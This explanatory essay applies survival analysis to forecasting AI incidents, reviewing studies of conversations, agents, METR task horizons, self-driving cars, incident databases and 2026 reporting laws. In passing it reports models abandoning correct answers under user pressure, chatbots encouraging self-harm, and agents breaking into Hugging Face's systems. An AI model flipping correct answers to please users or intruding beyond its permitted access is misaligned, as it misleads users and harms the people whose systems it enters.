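All of these alternatives require more incidents than estimating a single hazard ratio does, and with corrected squared error, the analyst must also estimate any difference between systems from the same few incidents. With 43 incidents, an analyst can probably estimate one or two extra parameters. These are best used to model a change that the analyst has independent reason to expect, such as one caused by a patch with a known date.

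## How the hazard changes in measured AI systems

An analyst could use studies of working AI systems to judge how the hazard is likely to change. Several researchers have fitted time-to-failure models to such systems, but none of the studies below measures the months from deployment to a first harm. They measure time in conversation turns, agent steps, minutes of human work or days of driving adjusted for mileage. Apart from the collisions of self-driving cars, the failures they record aren't incidents as the OECD defines them.

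### Conversations under pressure

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured how long language models stick to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. They put 700 questions from 39 academic subjects to nine models and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. They then sent up to eight follow-up messages to press the model to change its answer, for example by asking whether it was sure, claiming expertise or suggesting a wrong answer. Time is measured in these rounds, and the event is the first wrong answer. A conversation still correct after round eight is right-censored. The researchers tested a warning system on 140 conversations, of which 52 (37%) were censored.

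The hazard seems to rise during a conversation. In the other 88 test conversations, the first wrong answer came at round 5.7 on average. A constant hazard with the same share of failures would give an average of 3.9. The rise could come from accumulated pressure or from the order of the different kinds of message.

Li and colleagues compared Cox's model with accelerated failure time models and a random survival forest. The features included the language model's identity, the subject, and several measures of "drift", which is how far a message's meaning departs from that of earlier text. The table shows concordance (higher is better) and Brier scores (lower is better).

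| Model | Concordance | Brier score, average | Brier score, round 4 | Brier score, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 | 0.366 | 0.446 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 | 0.267 | 0.027 |
| Log-normal accelerated failure time | 0.872 | 0.180 | 0.265 | 0.000 |
| Log-logistic accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.187 | 0.266 | 0.062 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 | 0.262 | 0.084 |

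Schoenfeld tests of the proportional hazards assumption gave a p-value of 0.032 for drift between consecutive messages and showed no clear violation for cumulative drift or message length. When Li and colleagues let the effect of drift differ between language models, the p-value for those differences was 0.003. They conclude that non-proportional hazards make Cox's model a poor description of these conversations and help explain why the accelerated failure time models scored better.

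The scores don't support that explanation. A Weibull accelerated failure time model with one shape parameter for all conversations also has proportional hazards, yet its average Brier score is about half the Cox model's.

The Brier scores look wrong. A forecast of 50% for every conversation scores 0.25, and every model in the table did worse than that at round four. At round eight the log-normal model has a perfect score, although over a third of the 140 test conversations were still correct. The scoring probably counted every conversation as having failed by round eight, which would happen if it dropped the censored conversations or entered round eight as their event time. Either mistake favours a model that forecasts failure for every conversation.

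The Schoenfeld tests are better evidence that the effect of drift changes during a conversation, but they don't measure how much assuming a constant hazard ratio would worsen a forecast. In a dataset of 36,951 turns, even a small departure from proportional hazards could produce a p-value of 0.03.

Li and colleagues also report that cumulative drift protects a conversation, and they use the accelerated failure time models to confirm it. But total drift grows with every round, so if the totals in those models stop at the first wrong answer, a high total may only indicate that the conversation was long. The Cox model is less prone to this problem because it compares conversations at the same round.

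The warning system uses a Weibull model to estimate the chance of a wrong answer within the next two rounds, given that the conversation is still correct:

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t).

It warned before the first wrong answer in 76% of the failing conversations, with a median lead of two rounds, and gave a false alarm in 19% of the censored ones. About 67 of the 77 conversations with a warning therefore went on to fail. This share depends on how common failure was in the test. If only 1% of conversations failed, about 4% of warnings would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

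### Agents that can wait for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent either claimed the small reward, which ended the run, or kept waiting. The researchers ran agents built on eight language models 84,540 times. They varied the persona in the prompt, whether agents could see their peers' actions, and whether agents had to question themselves before acting. Agents claimed early in 14,025 runs, and the other 83% of runs are right-censored at step 20.

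The Kaplan–Meier curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. About 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step, and the hazard averaged less than 0.7% per step after that. Part of this fall in the hazard probably comes from pooling different personas. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult. Without the personas, the early spike was smaller and the hazard was flatter.

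The paper's median of about 17 steps for the agents that claimed early can't be right. Its restricted mean over all runs is 16.47 steps, and the agents that waited to the end account for nearly all of that, so the early claimers can have lasted only about five steps on average. The figure of 17 probably comes from averaging medians that include censored runs.

Bogdanov and colleagues estimated the effects of persona and other factors using a discrete-time hazard model with a separate baseline for each step and one constant odds ratio for each factor. The researchers did not test whether the ratios were constant across steps, and their hazard curves show that the ratios for the language models were not. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stays low almost throughout, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's is concentrated in the first two or three steps, and Llama-3.1-8B's peaks early and rises again from about step 14.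 Constant odds ratios cannot produce such different shapes from a shared baseline. With 14,025 events, the researchers could have estimated a separate effect for each language model in the early, middle and late steps.

These results are weak evidence about incidents, because claiming the reward broke no rule and the agents knew the run would end after 20 steps. A deployed agent usually has no known end point, so the late rise in hazard may not occur in real use.

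Some proposals for monitoring deployed agents assume proportional hazards. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) uses Cox's model to estimate how long an agent can keep operating reliably from signals such as trends in response time. It labels its survival curves "hypothesis".

### Does the hazard fall during a long task?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives agents tasks and compares their success with the time people need for the same work. It summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) treats results on 170 of these tasks as survival data and finds that a constant hazard per minute of human work fits roughly as well as METR's own curve. A constant hazard gives each model a half-life, so a model that succeeds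 on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

None of these runs has an exact failure time. A success on a 60-minute task shows only that T is greater than 60 minutes on this clock, and a failure shows only that T is 60 minutes or less. The censored likelihood treats each run like a system that an operator has inspected only once.

Ord's main example already showed weak signs of a falling hazard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A Weibull curve through both horizons has a shape of 0.83, and a shape below 1 means the hazard falls over time.

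In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that he found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. These are all below 1, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. In February Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and stopped assuming a constant hazard, because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. He put the typical value for AI models at about 0.6.

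The next table shows what each shape implies when the 50% horizon is one hour.

| Shape | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical AI model) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 31% |

A lower shape parameter means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. The 99% horizons in the last two rows are too short to describe any real task, which shows how far the curves are being extrapolated. Ord reports that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

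Ord also notes that the shape changed little as models improved, while the overall level of the hazard fell. If that is right, AI models have roughly proportional hazards relative to one another, though he did not test this. Their hazards are not proportional to human hazards. With a shape of 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans, the ratio of AI hazard to human hazard grows about fivefold between the first minute and the thousandth.

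Zhao shows that none of these curves can establish that the hazard falls within a task. As with the pooled recall hazard, differences between tasks can produce a shape below 1 even if the hazard is constant or rising within every task. Ord had mentioned the constant-hazard case in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Suppose a task of length t has cumulative hazard Z H(t), where Z is the task's difficulty and has the same distribution at every length. One run succeeds with probability exp(−Z H(t)), and two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z H(t)). If H grows as t to the power k, doubling H has the same effect as multiplying the task's length by 2^(1/k), so across tasks, two runs both succeed as often as one run does on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long.

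For example, suppose a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant within each task (k = 1), two runs of the same one-hour task should both succeed 45% of the time. If both succeed more often than that, k is above 1 and the hazard rises during the task.

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public releases of run data, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. The typical k for leading models was about 2.6 in the older release and 1.9 in the newer one. Both values point to a rising hazard. But when he used only the tasks whose human times METR had measured instead of estimated, the intervals for all ten leading models in the newer release included a constant hazard. The estimates of k are also too high if runs of the same task tend to fail together, for example because they share infrastructure.

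Even a correct k describes the hazard within a task only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao proves that end-of-task results usually cannot test this, so he designed an experiment that could. Each task was a chain of calculations. At each step, the model multiplied the previous answer by one listed number and added another. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version.

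Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a repeat with new chains, the two versions did equally well over the first six steps. Over steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one. The ratio between the two versions grew to about seven within 24 steps, so the hazards were not proportional.

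The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting value, its failure rate returned to roughly the level of the short version. This suggests that a deployed agent's hazard depends partly on how much material the agent has to handle at once, and that dividing up a job can reset the hazard if the agent has a correct intermediate result to start from.

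### Self-driving cars on public roads

Of the studies here, only those on self-driving cars follow systems over calendar time. California requires companies testing these cars to report each disengagement, which is when the software or the safety driver decides that the driver must take over. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

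A car can have many disengagements, so the model describes a rate of repeated events. For car i on day t, it is

λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the distance driven that day in thousands of miles and λ₀(t) is the company's rate per thousand miles. The likelihood is the censored likelihood again, except that observation continues after the first event. Many cars contribute only event-free driving. Cruise had 154 disengagements among 304 cars, so at least 150 of its cars had none.

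| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Rate per thousand miles at start | Rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Hong and colleagues gave each company its own λ₀(t), so they neither assumed nor tested a constant ratio between companies' rates. Their estimates suggest that the ratios changed a lot. Zoox's rate went from six to twelve times Waymo's, while Cruise's went from double Waymo's to about the same. Pony AI's went from a hundred times Waymo's to twice, but its starting rate is very uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

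The model assumes that all of a company's cars have the same disengagement rate per mile on a given day. Hong and colleagues tested this by giving each car its own frailty and found no sign of differences, with p-values of 0.84 and above. But the cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

The falling rates probably reflect better software, as Hong and colleagues conclude. But the data do not record whether a car was on a busy street or a freeway, so a move to easier roads would look the same as better software. Day zero is the same date for every car, whatever its age, so the curves show how a company's technology changed over two years rather than how a fixed system ages.

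These curves are also a poor guide to later years. For Waymo, two of them fit almost equally well, scoring 2,769.70 and 2,769.78 on a measure that penalises extra parameters. If we extend both by three years, the rate falls by about 90% under the first, a Gompertz curve, but by at most 60% under the second, the Musa–Okumoto model.

Collisions are closer to real incidents than disengagements are. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) modelled two years of collisions in the same way, with mileage as exposure and a separate curve for each of two manufacturers. The model does not assume a constant ratio between the two curves.

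The collision records name the manufacturer but not the individual car. If all of a manufacturer's cars have the same collision rate per mile, the fleet's daily mileage is enough to fit the model. But the analyst cannot tell whether some cars crash more than others, or when each car had its first collision. The Weibull growth curve that Zheng and colleagues use makes the collision rate eventually approach zero, regardless of the data.

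### Converting other clocks to months

For small risks per use, an analyst can convert any of these clocks to months with

hazard per month = uses per month × chance that a use fails × chance that a failure causes harm.

Rates per mile are the easiest to convert to calendar time. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,750 miles per active month. At the final rate of 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, each car would average 0.087 disengagements per month, which gives an 8% chance of at least one. If the rate and mileage stay the same, the mean time to the next disengagement is about 11 months for one car and three and a half days for a fleet of 100. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the "system" is the car or the fleet.

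For conversations, the mean time to a first incident depends mostly on numbers that the experiment by Li and colleagues does not provide. Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a month and one in 1,000 involves sustained pressure like that in the experiment. About 63% of the pressured conversations would include a wrong answer. The mean time to a first incident is then 13 years if one in 1,000 of these failures causes harm, and 16 months if one in 100 does.

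This calculation depends only on the total chance of failure per conversation, not on how the hazard rises from one round to the next, because each new conversation starts again at round one. The same is true of separate tasks. Task minutes also measure human labour rather than running time, since a time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace, and models usually finish the work much faster than people do (METR, 2026).

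The conversation and task experiments also keep each model fixed, so they cannot show how its hazard changes over months of updates and growing use. The self-driving data give some indication that the hazard falls, as does the falling recall hazard of medical devices. But a falling rate per use doesn't guarantee a falling hazard per month. Cruise's disengagement rate per mile halved each year on average. A fleet improving at that rate would still have a constant hazard per month if its monthly mileage doubled each year.

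## Unreported incidents and withdrawn systems

Every method so far has treated a system with no recorded incident as incident-free, but an incident may have gone unnoticed or unreported. If two of the seven systems with no recorded incident, among the ten, each had an unreported one at one year, the true total would be five incidents in 15 system-years instead of three in 17. The estimated hazard would rise from 0.176 to 0.33 per year, and the mean time to a first incident would fall from 5.7 years to 3.

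Companies that monitor their own AI systems still miss some failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Neither human reports nor automated monitoring is likely to catch harm to someone who doesn't know that an AI system was involved.

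### A likelihood with a reporting probability

Let p be the probability that a system's first incident gets into the records, and let F(c) = 1 − S(c) be the probability of an incident by the end of follow-up. The records show an incident at t only if it happens then and someone reports it, so it contributes

p f(t).

Silence now has two explanations. Either the system had no incident, with probability S(c), or it had one that nobody reported, with probability (1 − p)F(c). Together these give

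1 − pF(c).

When p = 1, this is the ordinary censored likelihood. The table shows a constant hazard fitted to the ten systems for four assumed values of p. The last column compares how probable the records are under each fit.

| Reporting probability | Hazard per year | Mean incident time (years) | Chance of an incident within 2 years | Probability of the records, relative to p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
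| 1 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 30% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 48% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 56% | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.69 |

The forecast changes by a factor of four while the fit hardly changes, so the analyst can't tell from the ten records which p is right.

Larger datasets don't help much when incidents are rare. If λc is small, F(c) is close to λc, and the likelihood for k reported incidents is approximately

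(pλ)ᵏ exp(−pλ × total time).

The timing and number of reported incidents depend almost entirely on the product pλ, where λ is the hazard and p is the probability that an incident is reported. Suppose 1,000 systems run for two years. A hazard of 0.01 per year with full reporting leads to 19.8 reports on average, and a hazard of 0.02 with half the incidents reported leads to 19.6. Reports come very slightly earlier under the higher hazard, but the analyst would need about 120,000 of them for that difference to reach twice its standard error, and the inference would still depend on the hazard being exactly constant. If systems can have repeated incidents, each with the same independent chance of being reported, the first reported incident has a hazard of exactly pλ, so no amount of data can distinguish a high hazard from a high reporting rate.

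The formula 1 − pF(c) is also the survival function of a cure model, in which p is the share of systems that will ever have an incident. In one of the curves fitted to the medical-device recalls, 9.1% of devices had a recall hazard of 0.47 per year and the rest would never be recalled. The same curve would arise if every device developed its first fault at that rate, after 2.1 years on average, and 9.1% of first faults led to a recall. Formal tests do little to prevent such misreadings. *No cure for cure models* gives an example in which analysts could wrongly conclude that a survival curve has levelled off, even after testing for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up.

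An analyst therefore needs outside evidence about p. If a regulator's file holds 50 incidents that companies had to report, and a news database contains 10 of them, the database's p is about 0.2 for incidents of that kind. It is probably lower for milder incidents, which interest journalists less.

Comparisons between systems are more reliable, but only when p, the probability that an incident is reported, is the same for both. If both hazards are low, p then cancels from their ratio. If journalists cover half the incidents involving consumer chatbots and one in twenty of those involving back-office software, the chatbots will look ten times as dangerous even when the risks are equal.

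Unreported incidents have almost no effect on squared error fitted to the reported times. The three reported incidents average 1.0 year, and adding the two hidden ones doesn't change that. In general, if the chance of a report doesn't depend on when an incident happens, the reported times estimate E[T | T ≤ C] whatever the reporting probability p is. This is no advantage, because squared error never uses the number of systems without a report and so ignores the incident rate as well as the unreported incidents. The censored likelihood errs in a known direction, and at low rates an analyst with an estimate of p can correct it by dividing the hazard by p, but no such correction can recover the incident rate from the one-year average.

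### Incidents that are not on record yet

Some incidents are missing only because the analyst collected the data too soon. Let R(u) be the probability that an incident is on record within time u of happening. An incident at t has had c − t to reach the records, so silence now contributes

1 − ∫₀ᶜ f(t) R(c − t) dt.

A recorded incident contributes f(t) times the probability of its delay.

Ignoring the reporting delay makes newer systems look safer. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per year and every incident takes 170 days to reach the records. The ordinary censored likelihood then estimates 0.078 per year for systems deployed two years ago and 0.054 for systems deployed one year ago, because the last 170 days, whose incidents are not yet recorded, are a larger part of a shorter follow-up. If every delay is 170 days, the analyst can correct this by ending follow-up 170 days before the collection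 date and ignoring any later incidents. If delays vary, the cut-off must be earlier, which removes more of the newest systems.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* instead keeps the recent months and scales up their incident counts, as epidemiologists do with late case reports. It uses 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. The researchers fitted a log-normal distribution to the delays and used it to estimate the share of incidents still unreported in each of the last six months. For example, if 80% of a month's incidents should be on record by now, four recorded incidents become an estimated five.

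This correction has three weaknesses. A month with no recorded incidents stays at zero however large the scaling factor is, and 57% of the months had none. The delay data cover only incidents already reported, so they miss the longest recent delays, as incubation-period data do in a growing outbreak. The six-month window may also be too short. The researchers chose it because 95% of the observed delays fell within it, but their fitted distribution, if its parameters are in days, puts 18% of delays beyond six months and 5% beyond three years.

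The next step is to divide incidents by exposure, a measure of how much people use the technology. For self-driving cars, the researchers used the autonomous miles that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile fell, and the researchers take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects wider deployment rather than growing danger. However, the fall could easily be chance (p = 0.27), and the rate divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

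Most AI systems have nothing like a car's odometer to record how much they are used. The same researchers measured exposure to deepfakes by counting the stars that users had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with each star losing half its weight every two years. Stars show interest in a tool, but a forecaster can't convert them into a number of uses.

California also requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days, which provides a mandatory series to compare with the news-based one. Companies reported at least one collision in every month the two series share, but the news-based database had no incident in 54% of those months. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it only to 0.20, so delay cannot explain most of the difference. The comparison doesn't give a value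 for p either, because it matches monthly totals instead of individual events, and the mandatory reports include collisions too minor to make the news.

The researchers conclude that no model of the database alone can recover the underlying risk. They propose that expert panels combine the data with what they know about deployment to judge, for example, whether a type of incident is rare or rapidly expanding. Such judgments may be enough for a regulator deciding where to look, but they don't provide an estimate of the hazard.

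### What the databases hold

Public incident records lack much of the necessary information. *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026) combined three public databases, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Fewer than half of them (4,276) have a recorded start date, and some of those dates are known only to the month or year.

The study then matched 1,901 incidents to companies that filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. Even in this better-documented group, only 1,036 incidents (54%) have a known start date, and the researchers had to date the other 865 by when a database recorded them. The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. They may have told customers or other authorities about more, but a forecaster who relied on these filings would miss nearly all of these incidents.

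Calculating the time to a system's first incident also requires linking the incident to that system, which often can't be done. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of misuse and malicious use, the records list no company that provided or deployed the AI. A company's name may still not identify the system, because a company such as Alphabet has many systems and versions, each with its own starting date.

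The databases define incidents differently. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Because a system may nearly cause harm before it actually does, the choice of database can change T itself. T can be earlier under the broader definition, but never later.

One database entry can also cover a single event or thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries covered one case each, but the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total because some described harm to many users.

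The largest gap in these databases is that they list only incidents. Computing a likelihood also requires the incident-free systems and their deployment dates, which better dates and names for the incidents would not supply. Mengesha and colleagues report that for most types of AI harm, figures on deployment and use do not exist or are not public. They recommend comparing trends instead of levels, because a reporting bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. However, the bias probably changes when journalists' interest in AI is changing quickly.

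News coverage can rise while incidents fall. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its operations. Coverage surged, so the news-based series shows risk rising after the suspension. But in the mandatory reports, Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero because its cars were off the road.

### When operators withdraw risky systems first

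Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after that crash. A single incident can therefore end follow-up for hundreds of systems that have had none. In other cases, an operator sees warning signs and retires a system before any incident occurs. The withdrawal time is then related to when an incident would have occurred, which violates the assumption of independent censoring.

Suppose an operator runs 100 systems, half with an incident hazard of 0.5 per year and half with 0.1, and retires every higher-hazard system that is still incident-free after six months. The analyst doesn't know which systems have the higher hazard. Over two years, about 20 systems have an incident. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the retired systems would have had incidents at the same rate as those still running, and it estimates the two-year risk at 26%. If the operator had retired none, about 41%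 of the systems would have had an incident.

An insurer covering this operator's systems until they are retired needs the 20% figure. The analyst can count it directly, without assuming independence, as long as the operator's habits don't change. A hospital that plans to keep such a system running needs the 41% figure, which the analyst can't get directly from the records.

We cannot tell from the records whether incidents and withdrawals are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, studied an organism exposed to several causes of death, of which only the first to occur is observed. The same mathematics applies to incidents and withdrawals. We can build a model in which the two are independent, using as their hazards the rates at which systems still running have incidents and leave service. Tsiatis proved that this model reproduces the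 observed data exactly, whatever the true dependence, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

His example has two causes with true rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and a joint survival function

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − θt₁t₂),

where θ measures the dependence. Read the first cause as an incident and the second as withdrawal. The true chance of going ten years without an incident, if nobody withdrew the system, is exp(−1), or 37%. With θ = 0.02, an analyst who assumed independence would calculate exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), which is 14% at ten years. The error has the opposite sign to the one above because here the systems due for an early incident tend to stay in service longest.

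*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds for proportional hazards and accelerated failure time models if the analyst has data on the systems' features. But the analyst must then assume that one of those models is correct.

We can bound the risk without assuming that withdrawals were unrelated to it. Suppose three of ten systems had incidents. Of the other seven, the operator withdrew three after one year and followed four for two years. The two-year risk is between 30%, if none of the withdrawn systems would have had an incident in their second year, and 60%, if all of them would have. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 36%. The upper bound needs to assume incidents only for withdrawn systems, not for those whose follow-up ended because the records closed on a fixed date, but many records don't distinguish the two.

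The same uncertainty affects forecast scores. If a model gives each of the ten systems a 30% chance of an incident within two years, its Brier score is between 0.21 and 0.33, depending on how many of the three withdrawn systems are counted as having had an incident. A forecast of 50% for every system scores 0.25 regardless, so the data can't show which forecast is better.

*Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) derives the narrowest possible bounds of this kind for Brier scores averaged over a period. The derivation uses the fact that each system has only one incident time, which must be the same at every horizon and for every model compared. Bounding each model's score separately can make the difference between models look more uncertain than it is. In the paper's three applications, the bounds supported the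 ranking from the usual weighted scores only for mortgage prepayments, where there was little censoring. For the other two datasets, the ranking depended on assuming that censoring was independent of event times.

A joint model of incidents and withdrawals gives a single answer instead of a range. Gueye, Helali and Wade (2026), in *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring*, study models in which a common shock can cause the event and the censoring at the same moment, as when an incident leads an operator to shut a system down immediately. If simultaneous cases count as incidents, the incident hazard in these models equals the incident rate among systems still running, so the ordinary estimate is correct. The withdrawal process remains uncertain. This result is reassuring when operators withdraw a system because of its own incident, but not when they act on warning signs. Other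 joint models allow for warning signs by assuming a particular form of dependence between incidents and withdrawals, but by Tsiatis's theorem that assumption cannot be tested from the records.

### Reporting rules and registers in December 2026

Laws could supply some of the missing data. California's rules for test cars, which cover both collisions and miles driven, are the closest to a complete system of any already in force. The rules for AI in general cover much less.

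California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws cover only a handful of developers, and neither requires the incident reports to be public.

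The threshold for mandatory reporting is also high. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a policy research organisation. GovAI recommends extending the rules to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near misses would give forecasters more events to learn from, but a model that predicts near misses does not necessarily predict harm.

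The European Union's AI Act covers many more systems. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. Delays that short would be a large improvement on the 117-day median in the public databases. But the reports go to national authorities, which have no duty to pool or publish them.

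The Act also provides for the missing list of incident-free systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to register most high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and education in an EU database, and to state whether each is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. An analyst could treat registration as a rough starting date and a change of status as the end of follow-up. The entries need not include usage figures, so the analyst would have to measure time to an incident in days.

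A 2026 amendment delayed the EU AI Act's main deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026), the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028. Article 73's incident-reporting rules apply only to high-risk systems, so few reports are likely before the duties for those systems begin. A system registered on the new deadline will not have two years of follow-up until December 2029. Even then, only the authorities will be able to link it to a reported incident, unless they publish the reports.
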